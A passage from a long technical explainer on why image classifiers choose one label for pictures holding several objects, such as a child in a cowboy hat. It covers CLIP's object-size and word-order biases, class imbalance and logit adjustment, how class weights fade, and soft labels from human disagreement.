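| OpenAI's CLIP | 65.2 | 43.0 | 51.5 |
| CLIP trained on LAION | 85.5 | 39.4 | 45.5 |
| CLIP trained on DataComp | 85.2 | 36.7 | 46.6 |
| SigLIP | 77.7 | 36.6 | 47.1 |
| NegCLIP | 61.7 | 44.0 | 49.0 |

The last column is the closest to how CLIP labels a photograph. The largest object wins about half the time there, a clear advantage but much weaker than in the generated scenes. One likely reason is that the largest object in a photograph may be only slightly larger than the next. The figures for the four objects add up to 100 for each model, so they seem to leave out matches to objects that weren't in the picture.

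Large objects cover more of a transformer's patches. In 8,000 generated scenes with one large and two small objects, Abbasi and colleagues found that the class token also gave the large object more attention. Average pooling has a similar effect, since an object gains influence by filling more cells.

The text encoder has its own bias, towards the object a caption mentions first. When a caption listed four objects, the encoder matched it most closely to the caption naming only the first object 44 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the model. Abbasi and colleagues trace this to the training captions. In a sample of 200,000 pictures from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, captions usually mentioned the largest object early. The bias also grew as one model's training went from 2 to 10 billion examples. Two encoders trained only on text matched the last object most often,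 which supports the idea that learning from pictures contributes to the bias.

Newer models have the same weakness. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that adding copies of the uninformative sentence "This is a photo." before a caption made CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 worse at matching the caption with its picture.

Word order can matter when a caption names both objects. It can't explain a choice between "a photo of a child" and "a photo of a cowboy hat", because each caption names only one. Abbasi and colleagues had models choose between a correct caption and one that named an absent object. OpenAI's CLIP was right 99.6 percent of the time when the largest object came first in the correct caption and the absent object came first in the wrong one. When both came last, it was right 52.2 percent of the time. A tester should therefore try both "a child and a cowboy hat" and "a cowboy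 hat and a child".

It is less clear what happens to the object that loses. Chew and colleagues broke down CLIP's numbers for a picture into a weighted list of words. When a picture of a table had a dog at its centre, the list included "dog" and "puppy", but both words disappeared when the dog was near the edge. Yet *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that a linear layer could extract the attributes of individual objects from CLIP's numbers for an image. Its accuracy was about 0.9 for scenes with two objects and about 0.6 for crowded ones.

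The methods probably account for much of this disagreement. Chew and colleagues used a breakdown that favours short lists of words, so it can omit a faint trace of a dog, while a linear layer is trained to pick up whatever trace there is. The second study also used simple geometric objects, which may be easier to separate than a dog and a table. If a similar trace of the hat survives when CLIP answers "child", the numbers CLIP computes for the image still contain information about the hat, even though the hat caption scored lower.

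That comparison has a large effect on pictures with several objects. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* used mean average precision to measure how well CLIP's scores for each of 80 classes rank photographs that contain the class above those that don't. CLIP scored 36.9 percent, and a ResNet-101 fine-tuned on the task scored 78.5 percent. The researchers would have expected CLIP to score 65.8 percent, based on how often its top answer was right. They attribute the shortfall to CLIP's focus on the most prominent object. Softmax may also contribute, since they apply it to CLIP's scores and it makes the classes compete.

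### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model, such as GPT-4o, takes both pictures and text as input and writes its label as text, so the wording of the prompt affects the label. The prompts in Kisel and colleagues' tests asked for the main or dominant object. A model that answers "child" to such a prompt may simply be following the instruction, so the answer is little evidence of whether it favours the features of children over those of hats.

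The five models tested had no particular trouble with pictures that had several valid labels. When any valid label counted as correct, GPT-4o scored 82.3 percent on these pictures and 81.1 percent on pictures with one label. InternVL3.5, an openly available model, scored 76.9 and 67.7 percent. Scores that accept any valid label don't show which object a model chose.

In another of their tests, which comes closer to that question, the models chose the main object in each of a sample of 625 pictures from four options, which included ImageNet's original label, a label from the new annotations and random wrong answers. For 36 of the pictures, the annotators had rejected the original label and given a single new one. For these, GPT-4o chose the new label 52 percent of the time, InternVL3.5 53 percent and LLaVA-OneVision 59 percent.

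The annotators considered one of the two labels wrong, so an even split doesn't necessarily mean that the models had no preference between two good labels. The annotators' judgement wasn't always reliable, though. In a second check of such pictures, limited to those where GPT-4o had disagreed with the new label, annotators found the new label entirely wrong about half the time. The split also has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points because it is based on only 36 pictures. Kisel and colleagues report narrower intervals, but these come from repeating the test on the same pictures and don't include the uncertainty from having so few.

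The sample also had 221 pictures with several valid labels, including the original one, which makes them more like the child in the hat. GPT-4o chose a valid label 99.8 percent of the time, but this score has the same limitation. The study therefore doesn't show what these models do when two labels are both valid. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may behave differently.

Size and prominence probably matter too. For an ImageNet picture of a lens cap on a camera, Qwen3-VL answered "camera lens", which isn't an ImageNet class. Like the hat, the cap is a small object on a larger one, but a single picture can't establish a pattern.

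Kisel and colleagues also found that when they sent ten pictures from the same class in one request, the models often gave all ten the same label. GPT-4o's accuracy, measured against the original labels, rose from 75.8 percent with mixed classes to 86.0 percent with a single class per request. If a tester sends ten pictures of children in cowboy hats together, the labels may not be independent, so it is safer to send each picture separately.

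### One strength number per feature

If features compete in a consistent way, researchers should be able to rank them and predict which of two will win before testing them against each other. Researchers tried this in 2026 with text classifiers. In one example, they trained a classifier to separate computer code with Spanish wording from English prose. It could do this by learning the difference between the languages or the difference between code and prose. When they tested it on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features point to different classes, it classified the texts by language.

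They repeated this with 37 features, including tone, jargon, capital letters and whether a text contained lies. These made 663 usable pairs. For each pair, they trained classifiers on both possible ways of matching the features, which gave 1,326 contests. They built the classifiers from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, either by fine-tuning all its weights or by leaving them unchanged and training a probe, a single linear layer, on the model's internal activations.

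The researchers gave each feature a single strength, *s*, chosen so that

gap ≈ *s*(A) − *s*(B)

where the gap is the average log-odds in favour of feature A's class when the two features conflict. This is the same kind of quantity as the logit gap between "cowboy hat" and "child". To use invented numbers, a feature with a strength of 6 should beat one with a strength of 2 by 4 points, which corresponds to a probability of about 98 percent. When the researchers left one pair out, calculated the strengths from the others and predicted the missing result, they named the winner correctly for 92.4 percent of pairs after fine-tuning and 96.5 percent with the probe.

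Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Both run through an entire text, as a large object fills much of a picture. Lying was among the weakest. Making a losing feature more intense, for example by turning every sentence into an obvious lie, moved the fine-tuned classifiers by about 3.7 points on average, enough to reverse 58 percent of the near-ties but not the clear wins. Intensifying the feature barely affected the probe.

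Naming the intended feature in the prompt, for instance by saying to classify texts by how many specific figures they contain, had a larger practical effect. Fine-tuned classifiers relied more on the named feature in the large majority of the 1,326 cases, although they relied less on some of the strongest features when those were named. Naming had little effect on the probe, even though the model had processed the instruction along with the text. Naming a feature seems to change how a fine-tuned model uses the features more than how it represents them.

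An automated AI system ran most of the experiments, and the researchers did not review its code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, but they give the overall account about an 80 percent chance of being right. They are most concerned about the process that generated the texts.

Some results also show that a single ranking of features can't always predict which one a classifier will learn. Reversing which values of two features went together sometimes changed the winner. One classifier learned mood when confident texts were happy and hesitant ones sad, but learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. When the researchers moved from two features to six, the probe and the fine-tuned classifier agreed less about which were strong. The 92.4 percent figure came from two-feature contests, so it may be even less reliable as a guide to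 an image classifier with hundreds of classes.

### Predictions for the child and the hat

The table applies these findings to an ordinary portrait of a child in a cowboy hat. Its entries are inferences from the experiments, not measurements of these two classes.

| Factor | Child | Cowboy hat | Which label it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area in the picture | Usually large | Usually smaller | "child" |
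| Variation within the class | Age, hair, clothing and pose all differ | The brim and crown differ less | "cowboy hat" |
| Overlap with other classes | High if the list includes "boy" or "adult" | High if the list includes "sombrero" | Depends on the list |
| Absence from training images | The face may be turned away or hidden | The hat is nearly always visible | "cowboy hat", slightly |
| Position, for models like CLIP | Near the centre | Near the top edge | "child" |

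The factors point in different directions and nobody has established their relative weights, so they don't predict the label. The child's larger size doesn't guarantee that it wins, since a single pixel outweighed a whole handwritten digit. The child's face might also make the hat label more likely, as a uniform may for "pickelhaube".

We can use the experiments to predict the direction in which some changes would shift the result. Enlarging the hat should move the logit gap towards "cowboy hat". Retraining on hats with more varied colours, materials and shapes should weaken each hat feature's effect on the label. Adding "sombrero" as a class should do the same, because a wide brim would no longer indicate just one class. If a picture of a child in a hat is close to a tie, any of these changes could switch the label.

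A tester can also get an early indication of which class has the easier features. Following Hermann and Lampinen, the tester takes an untrained copy of the network and trains one linear layer to detect children and another to detect cowboy hats, using pictures that show only one of the two. If the hat is much easier to detect, it starts training with an advantage. This test takes little computation compared with training a whole network, but it misses features that become easy to extract only after training.

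Another test, on the trained network, checks whether each feature has a single strength. The tester combines each class with a third, such as "dog". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "hat" outscores "dog" by 5 points and "child" outscores "dog" by 2. "Hat" should then outscore "child" by about 3. If the measured gap is close to 3, the two classes probably compete in much the same way whatever they are paired with. A very different gap would mean that something about this particular combination matters. Perhaps the hat hides the child's hair, or the network has learned to associate hats with faces.

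The controlled experiments leave out that kind of interaction. The objects in the circle-and-square pictures never overlapped, whereas a hat covers part of the head. Wolff and Wolff also trained each network on only 1,500 simple drawings, and a model trained on millions of photographs can use many more features. Their classes all had the same number of training images, while a real collection may contain far more pictures of children than of cowboy hats.

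## How the balance of training classes changes the label

If a training set has 900 pictures labelled "child" and 100 labelled "cowboy hat", "child" is the safer guess when a picture is hard to classify. A network learns to favour "child" in these cases, and we can calculate the size of the effect with elementary probability.

### The odds rule

Let *x* stand for the features of an image. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image with those features has the label "cowboy hat" is

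P(hat | *x*) = P(*x* | hat) × P(hat) / P(*x*)

Here P(hat) is the share of training images labelled "cowboy hat", P(*x* | hat) is the share of those images that have the features, and P(*x*) is the share of all images that have them. The formula for "child" contains the same P(*x*), so dividing one formula by the other removes it:

P(hat | *x*) / P(child | *x*) = [P(*x* | hat) / P(*x* | child)] × [P(hat) / P(child)]

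The evidence ratio is how much more probable the features are under one class than under the other. The odds of the two labels equal this ratio times the ratio of the class frequencies. A softmax network that has learned from its training images without memorising them should give roughly these odds, because its training loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each label occurs with those features.

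In an invented border case, the picture's features occur in 3 percent of hat images and 1 percent of child images, so the evidence favors the hat 3 to 1. If the classes were the same size, the probability of "cowboy hat" would be 0.75. In the collection of 900 child images and 100 hat images, those features occur in nine child images and three hat images, so the probability is 3/12, or 0.25. The table applies the rule to other evidence ratios.

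| Evidence ratio, hat to child | P(hat) with equal classes | P(hat) with 900 child and 100 hat images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 30 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

A clear picture of a hat, at 1,000 to 1, hardly changes. In terms of logits, the rule becomes a sum:

gap = ln(evidence ratio) + ln(100/900) = ln(evidence ratio) − 2.2

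The imbalance reduces every picture's gap by the same 2.2 points, but it changes the label only where the evidence favours the hat by less than 9 to 1. It therefore mainly affects the labels of borderline pictures, and someone who tests the network only on clear pictures may not notice it.

The 0.25 isn't necessarily a mistake, because "child" is the better guess for this picture if future pictures come in the same proportions as the training pictures. It becomes a mistake if hats are more common in future pictures than in the training pictures, or if the user cares as much about hats as about children. For the second case, *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) uses the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates for each class. A program that answered "child" to everything would be wrong on 10 percent of this collection, but its balanced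 error would be 50 percent.

### When the labels of combined images outweigh the class counts

The calculation above took the evidence ratio as given. For a picture of a child in a cowboy hat, that ratio depends on how the dataset labels other such pictures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 of the 100 hat images also show a child and 9 of the 900 child images show a cowboy hat.

| | Labelled "cowboy hat" | Labelled "child" |
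|---|---|---|
| All images | 100 | 900 |
| Images showing both | 40 | 9 |
| Share showing both | 40% | 1% |

Of the 49 training images that show both a child and a cowboy hat, 40 have the label "cowboy hat". Given only that a new picture shows both, the best estimate of the probability that its label is "cowboy hat" is therefore 40/49, or 0.82, even though the collection has nine times as many child images. The odds rule gives the same answer. The evidence ratio is 40 percent to 1 percent, or 40 to 1, and multiplying it by 100/900, the ratio of hat images to child images, gives odds of 4.4 to 1.

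Weighting the two classes equally removes the factor of 100/900, so the odds return to 40 to 1 and the probability of "cowboy hat" rises to 0.98. Balancing the classes therefore makes the problem worse for someone who wants such pictures labeled "child".

Images that show both can also make up a larger share of the child class than of the hat class. If 5 of the hat images and 90 of the child images showed both, the estimate for "cowboy hat" would be 5/95, or 0.05. Balancing the classes would raise it to 0.33, but the label would still be "child".

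The first thing to check is therefore how many of the training images that show both objects have each label, followed by the class totals. A person can look through 1,000 pictures in an afternoon. In a larger collection, a detector can search the child images for hats and the hat images for children, and a person can confirm what it finds. Shares based on small counts are less certain. For example, a share of 40 out of 49 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

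The pickelhaube pictures, which include many uniforms, may be a real example of such an uneven split. If no training picture contains both objects, the network has no split to learn and has to combine what it learned about children with what it learned about hats. The class totals then matter more, as do the size and variation of each feature.

### Where a network stores the class balance

The constant *b*ₖ in each class's logit is the natural place for a fixed shift such as the 2.2 points above. Kim, Hong and Kim, in *De-biasing Neural Networks with Estimated Offset for Class Imbalanced Learning*, worked out what the constant should be if the features of every class follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread:

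*b*ₖ = ln P(*k*) − *q*ₖ

P(*k*) is the frequency of class *k*, and *q*ₖ is half the score that the class's weights give to its own average features. The test used a small ResNet trained on ImageNet-LT, a deliberately uneven version of ImageNet with 5 to 1,280 training images per class. The trained constants did follow the class frequencies.

As a simple fix, several earlier methods delete the constants. This removes the penalty on rare classes, ln P(*k*), but it also removes a term that penalized frequent classes, because *q*ₖ turned out to be larger for those classes. Kim, Hong and Kim instead trained the network so that *q*ₖ was about the same for every class. The table gives accuracy in percent on test sets with equal numbers of images per class. Places2-LT is a similar collection of scenes.

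| Training images in the class | ImageNet-LT: ordinary training | ImageNet-LT: their method | Places2-LT: ordinary training | Places2-LT: their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 47.4 | 49.9 | 45.2 | 38.0 |
| 20 to 100 | 7.9 | 40.6 | 23.8 | 39.9 |
| Fewer than 20 | 0.1 | 31.4 | 8.1 | 40.7 |

On Places2-LT, the rare classes improved while the frequent ones got worse, as the odds rule would predict. On ImageNet-LT, even the frequent classes improved slightly, so the method probably changed the features as well as the balance between labels.

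The weights are a less dependable sign of imbalance than the constants. Menon and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small photographs, with uneven class sizes. With one common training algorithm, frequent classes had larger weights. With another, Adam, the weights were unrelated to frequency or smaller for frequent classes, although both algorithms gave about the same balanced error. *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) also finds that weight sizes adapt to the scale and spread of the features, and uses the constants to measure imbalance instead.

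Imbalance affects more than this last step. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. The network could tell the two frequent digits apart by training step 40, frequent digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. Networks may also learn rare classes less well. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that networks eventually fit their rare training images, but by overfitting, so what they learn about those classes doesn't carry over to new pictures.

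*Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) describes earlier proofs that, in simplified networks trained on classes of two sizes, all the small classes end up with the same weights once the imbalance passes a threshold. If "cowboy hat" and "sombrero" were both rare, such a network could learn to recognize that a picture shows one of the rare classes but be unable to distinguish between them. Real networks are more constrained than these models, so this result is better read as a limit that they approach as imbalance becomes severe.

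### Resampling, class weights and logit adjustment

Resampling changes how often each class appears in training. Using only 100 of the 900 child images, or using each hat image nine times, makes the classes equal. The first method discards 800 examples of children, and the second makes it easier for the network to memorise those particular hats.

Class weights multiply the loss for each hat image by nine without changing the training images, so one mistake on a hat counts as much as nine mistakes on children.

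Logit adjustment subtracts the log of each class's frequency from its logit:

adjusted *z*ₖ = *z*ₖ − τ ln P(*k*)

With τ = 1, this adds 2.3 to the logit for "cowboy hat" and 0.1 to the logit for "child", which restores the missing 2.2 points. The adjustment works on a trained network, so a tester can apply it in minutes and count how many labels change. Menon and colleagues note that the idea is old. They also build the adjustment into the training loss, but warn against combining the two versions because that would correct for the imbalance twice.

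If they work as intended, all of these methods have the same effect. They move the 3-to-1 border case from 0.25 to 0.75 and the picture of the child in the hat from 0.82 to 0.98, and leave the clear hat picture near 0.99. With repeated hat images, for example, the 40 combined pictures labelled "cowboy hat" count as 360 against the 9 labelled "child", and 360/369 is 0.98. None of the methods adjusts for how the dataset labels combined images.

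The right target is the class balance in use, which isn't always equal. If hats make up 30 percent of the pictures in use, the tester can subtract the log of each class's training frequency from its score and add the log of its frequency in use. The 3-to-1 border case then has odds of 3 × 30/70, or 9 to 7, in favor of hat, which is a probability of 0.56.

Menon and colleagues compared ordinary training with both versions of logit adjustment. The figures are balanced error rates in percent, so lower is better. iNaturalist is a collection of wildlife photographs with naturally uneven class sizes.

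| | CIFAR-10, uneven | CIFAR-100, uneven | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2 | 61.6 | 53.1 | 38.7 |
| Adjusted after training, τ = 1 | 22.6 | 58.2 | 49.7 | 34.0 |
| Adjusted after training, best τ | 19.1 | 57.9 | 49.6 | 33.8 |
| Adjusted in the loss | 22.3 | 56.1 | 48.9 | 33.6 |

The gains are moderate. Many of the remaining errors on rare classes probably come from weak features, which no fixed shift can correct. The row for the best τ somewhat overstates the gain because it uses whichever value gave the best result. The choice of τ still matters, because networks are often overconfident. If a network's logit gaps are twice as large as the evidence justifies, restoring 2.2 points corrects only half of the imbalance, and τ should be 2.

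Subtracting the class counts may also be the wrong correction. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) points out that this assumes the network has learned the training proportions accurately. It proposes estimating the network's actual bias toward each class from its predictions and subtracting that instead.

### Why class weights can wear off

Class weights, a popular remedy for imbalance, can lose their effect. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They varied the class weights from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and trained each version for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training images).

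They then tested the networks on new pictures of cats and dogs, on CIFAR-10's eight other classes, such as trucks, and on 1,000 images of random noise. The other classes are a useful test because neither label is right, so the evidence for cat or dog should often be weak. The odds rule predicts that weighting has the largest effect when the evidence is weak.

Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks called "dog". By the end they had no clear effect, whether the images showed cats and dogs, other things or noise. On average, 82 percent of the differently weighted networks gave the same label to a given picture of a cat or dog, and 74 percent did so for a given picture of something else. Among networks that differed only in their random starting point, 78 and 71 percent agreed. The comparison slightly favours the first pair of figures, because Byrd and Lipton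 took a majority vote over nine starting points for each weight. Even so, changing the weights seems to have mattered no more than changing the random start.

The likely reason is that the push from each training image shrinks roughly in proportion to exp(−gap), where the gap is the lead of the correct logit. A weight of 9 multiplies the push by 9, and an extra 2.2 points of gap cancels it. Those 2.2 points matter a lot when typical gaps are one or two points. But if the network can label every training image correctly, the gaps keep growing, and an extra 2.2 points in a gap of 50 hardly moves the boundary between the classes. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of how the effect of weighting fades.

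Memorisation also limits when the estimate of 0.82 for the child in the hat applies. A network that trains long enough to memorise the 49 combined images will give each one a probability near 0 or 1. Its label for a new picture then depends on which memorised images the picture resembles, although most of the 49 are labelled "cowboy hat".

When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cat or dog images from the training set, the networks assigned more images of every kind, including noise, to the larger class. Adding class weights to compensate didn't restore the balance. Byrd and Lipton suggest using fewer images of the larger class instead of weights when the training set is big enough.

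The effect of class weights doesn't always fade. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, preserved some of it, apparently by limiting how far the logits grow. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training but doesn't penalise large weights, didn't preserve the effect. In a ResNet, class weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs as long as the network used batch normalisation, a step that rescales the features during training. Byrd and Lipton couldn't explain this. ResNets normally include that step, so the result for the plain network may not apply to many classifiers in use. The effect can also take a long time to fade. In a language model usually fine-tuned for three or four epochs, it took more than 100.

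Later work mostly supports the original finding. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment, and the effect of the weights vanished within 500 epochs. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that weights help early in training. In their experiment with four digits, the weighted network was learning the frequent and rare digits at similar rates by step 70, while the unweighted one needed 183 steps to separate the rare digits.

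In a simplified network, the time to learn each distinction has an exact formula. If the frequent classes have *R* times as many images as the rare ones, the last distinction takes √*R* times as long to learn as the first. At 9 to 1, that is three times as long. With class weights based on the square root of the frequencies, the last distinction takes only about 12 percent longer than the first at that ratio, and never more than 41 percent longer however uneven the classes are. Training with and without these weights eventually gives the same result, so the benefit depends on stopping early. The analysis covers only training images and uses a simpler loss than most classifiers do.

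A common shortcut is to keep a trained network's features and retrain only its last layer with class weights. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) shows that these weights can work well, but that the best ones may differ considerably from those based on class frequencies. No weight makes the error rates of the two classes equal when the layer has too many parameters for the share of training images in the rare class. A tester who uses this shortcut should choose the weights by trying several on held-out pictures.

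### A test on wildlife photographs

*Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) studied class balance together with disputed labels. Camera traps photograph passing animals automatically, and volunteers then identify the species. The main collection came from Laikipia County in Kenya and covered 17 classes. Volunteers labelled 118,736 images, with 12 votes on each. An expert labelled another 10,260, which formed the test set.

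The researchers tried three thresholds for accepting a volunteer label for training, requiring at least 66 percent, at least 90 percent or all of the votes to agree. A lower threshold admits more pictures, including more difficult ones, but also more wrong labels. For each threshold, they trained one ResNet-50 on a balanced set of 700 images per class and another on an unbalanced set of all the images that met the threshold. They repeated each experiment with three random starts.

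Raising the share of votes that had to agree made the classes more even, as well as changing the number of images. At 66 percent agreement, the unbalanced set had 44,622 pictures of impala, a common antelope. The next largest class, dikdik, had 35 percent as many, and the smallest, warthog, had 2 percent. When all the votes had to agree, four other classes had more than half as many pictures as impala, and the smallest, helmeted guineafowl, had 4 percent as many. On an index where a higher value means more even classes, the sets scored 2.18 at 66 percent agreement, 2.31 at 90 percent and 2.42 at 100 percent.

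Much of the change seems to come from the impala. The unanimous set had 351 helmeted guineafowl, so it must have had roughly 9,000 impala, about a fifth of the number at the lowest threshold. Volunteers often disagreed about impala, perhaps because several antelopes look alike, and requiring unanimity removed the pictures they disagreed on.

With balanced training, the lowest threshold, 66 percent, gave the best accuracy, and its advantage was greatest on pictures that had divided the volunteers. If the network had first trained on ImageNet, this threshold was slightly better even on the easiest pictures. Without ImageNet training, it was better only on the three hardest of the five difficulty levels. The hardest level had just 92 test pictures, so its results are less certain.

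The effect of the lower threshold varied by species. It improved results most for helmeted guineafowl, which volunteers identified least accurately, but worsened them for elephants in networks that hadn't trained on ImageNet. In a second collection, from the Serengeti in Tanzania, the lowest threshold again did best overall, by a smaller margin. Training first on disputed Serengeti pictures didn't consistently improve results on the Kenyan pictures.

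For the unbalanced sets, the researchers used only networks that had first trained on ImageNet. The table compares these with networks trained on the balanced sets.

| Test pictures | Accuracy with unbalanced training |
|---|---|
| Impala, vulturine guineafowl, plains zebra, dikdik, elephant, baboon | Higher at every threshold |
| Helmeted guineafowl, buffalo, livestock, vervet monkey, camel, warthog | Lower at every threshold |
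| Grévy's zebra, other birds, giraffe, hare, hippopotamus | Mixed |
| Pictures with little or moderate disagreement | Slightly higher |
| Pictures with strong disagreement | Often lower |

The first row contains common classes and the second mostly rare ones. The differences for single species were generally about 5 to 10 percentage points. The common species had far more training images in the unbalanced sets, so their gains don't isolate the effect of balance. The losses are better evidence, because accuracy on warthogs fell at the 66 percent threshold even though the unbalanced set had about 900 warthogs and the balanced set had 700.

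Lowering the threshold also helped in the unbalanced sets, at every level of difficulty, although it made the class sizes less even. Some rare classes, including warthog, camel and helmeted guineafowl, clearly gained. For these, having more pictures, and more varied ones, seems to have helped more than the greater imbalance hurt.

The most direct evidence for the odds rule comes from two pairs of easily confused species. Plains zebras were more common than Grévy's zebras, and vulturine guineafowl were more common than helmeted guineafowl. Networks trained on balanced classes confused the species in each pair at similar rates in both directions. Networks trained on unbalanced classes tended to mistake the rarer species for the more common one and seldom did the reverse. This is what one would expect if many of these pictures fit both species about equally well and the class frequencies decide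 the label.

The volunteers made the same one-sided mistakes, possibly because they too had come to expect the common species. Hockerts and colleagues see this as a practical problem because projects often compare a network's labels with those of volunteers and send only the disagreements to an expert. If both label a Grévy's zebra as a plains zebra, no expert checks the picture.

The study excluded most pictures in which people had recorded more than one species, so it tested ambiguous images rather than pictures that contain two classes, such as the child in the hat.

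## Images on which people disagree too

Suppose a photograph taken from behind shows a small person in a cowboy hat, who could be a child or a short adult. If a classifier has a class for each, a list of valid labels doesn't help, because only one is true and the picture doesn't show which. If 60 people out of 100 say "child" and 40 say "adult", the vote doesn't establish which is true either.

Some researchers propose keeping both numbers. The target for the picture is then a soft label of 0.6 for "child" and 0.4 for "adult", and a good network gives probabilities close to those shares.

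### Scoring a network against 100 answers

Accuracy can't measure how closely a network's probabilities match the split in people's answers. Suppose 60 of 100 people label an image "child", and one network gives that label a probability of 0.99 while another gives it 0.6. Both networks output "child", so they have the same accuracy. Both are right if the majority answer counts as correct, and both match 60 of the 100 answers if each answer counts separately.

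Log loss, the quantity that standard training reduces, does tell them apart. For a single answer, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that answer. Averaged over the 100 people, it is

confident network: −(0.6 × ln 0.99 + 0.4 × ln 0.01) = 1.85

cautious network: −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.67

Nearly all of the confident network's loss comes from the 40 people who said "adult", an answer it gave a 1% probability. The table adds other invented networks and shows what happens if the dataset records only the label "child".

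| Probability of "child" | Label | Log loss if only "child" is recorded | Log loss against the 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | "child" | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 0.90 | "child" | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.60 | "child" | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | tie | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.40 | "adult" | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The confident network does worse than a coin toss when scored against the 100 answers. It even does worse than the network in the last row, which outputs the minority label. Scoring against a single recorded label reverses the order, and 0.99 is then the best of the five. Training on single labels therefore pushes a network to become confident about pictures that people disagree about.

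Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, split this log loss into two parts. One is the entropy of the human answers, which measures how divided people are. It is 0.67 here, and no network's log loss can be lower. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from giving the wrong probabilities, which is 1.18 for the confident network and zero for the cautious one. The KL divergence is better than the total log loss for comparing pictures, because it leaves out the entropy, which differs from one picture to the next.

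The target is only an estimate. If 60 of 100 people choose "child", the margin of error is about 10 points, so a network that gives "child" 0.55 may be just as good as one that gives it 0.6.

### CIFAR-10H

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test of this idea in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which people often disagree about because the images are only 32 pixels wide. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2,571 people each sorted 200 images into the ten classes. The researchers excluded 14 people who had failed attention checks, which left 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per image. They called the resulting dataset CIFAR-10H.

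The argument for training on the share of people who chose each label starts from the goal of training, which is a low loss on the labels of future pictures. The majority answer is the ideal target for that goal only if every other class has a probability of zero, which is untrue of a blurred animal that might be a cat or a dog. Nobody can observe the true probabilities, so people's answers serve as the estimate.

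Peterson and colleagues trained eight convolutional network designs with the original single labels and, separately, with the human shares. Since they had used the test images for training, they tested the networks on CIFAR-10's 50,000 ordinary training images. They also tested them on collections that were progressively less like CIFAR-10. The least similar, ImageNet-Far, substitutes related animals, such as gazelles for deer. The table gives averages over the eight designs, scored against single labels.

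| Test images | Accuracy, single labels | Accuracy, human shares | Log loss, single labels | Log loss, human shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Accuracy rose a little overall and more on the less familiar images. Log loss improved much more, because the networks trained on the share of people who chose each label were far less confident when they were wrong.

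Networks predicted people's answers better when trained on the shares for each picture than on the average shares for its class. Peterson and colleagues also fine-tuned networks that had already learned CIFAR-10 and scored them against people's answers to held-out pictures. For VGG, the log loss was 0.54 with the original labels, 0.42 with the class averages, and 0.34 with each picture's own shares. Drawing one person's answer at random each time a picture came up worked about as well, with a loss of 0.35. This fits the earlier calculation that a network can learn a split from single labels if the labels are split.

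*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) points out that asking many people also corrects wrong labels, and that a network may benefit from these corrections rather than from the spread of answers. Peterson and colleagues compared the human shares with the original labels, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed to the gain in accuracy.

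Singh and colleagues compared training on the shares with training on the majority answer, using 1,103 CIFAR-10H images chosen to cover all levels of disagreement. Accuracy was about the same, at 78.1 percent with the shares and 78.5 percent with the majority answer, but the shares lowered the KL divergence from 0.60 to 0.41. Pavlovic and colleagues did find small gains in accuracy on handwritten digits after a similar control. The main benefit of the shares seems to be that networks learn how unsure to be, although Singh and colleagues didn't test less familiar images, where Peterson and colleagues had found the larger gain.

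### Pictures made to fall between two classes

Each photograph in CIFAR-10H shows a real object, however blurred, but a generated picture can lie between two classes without showing any real object. Vlaar (2021), in *Examining Neural Network Behavior at the Classification Boundary*, studied such pictures using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An image generator produced pictures that change gradually from one digit to another, and human volunteers and neural networks classified them.

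Networks with the same accuracy on MNIST's ordinary test images behaved differently on these pictures. Most of the ordinary images are easy to read, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to how a network handles a shape halfway between a 3 and a 5.

Vlaar also trained the networks several times. On images that people found hard, predictions varied less between runs as test accuracy rose. This could be good or bad, depending on whether each run gives two digits similar probabilities, as a divided group of people would, or all the runs confidently choose the same digit. Vlaar leaves open how a network should behave on an image that could belong to more than one class.

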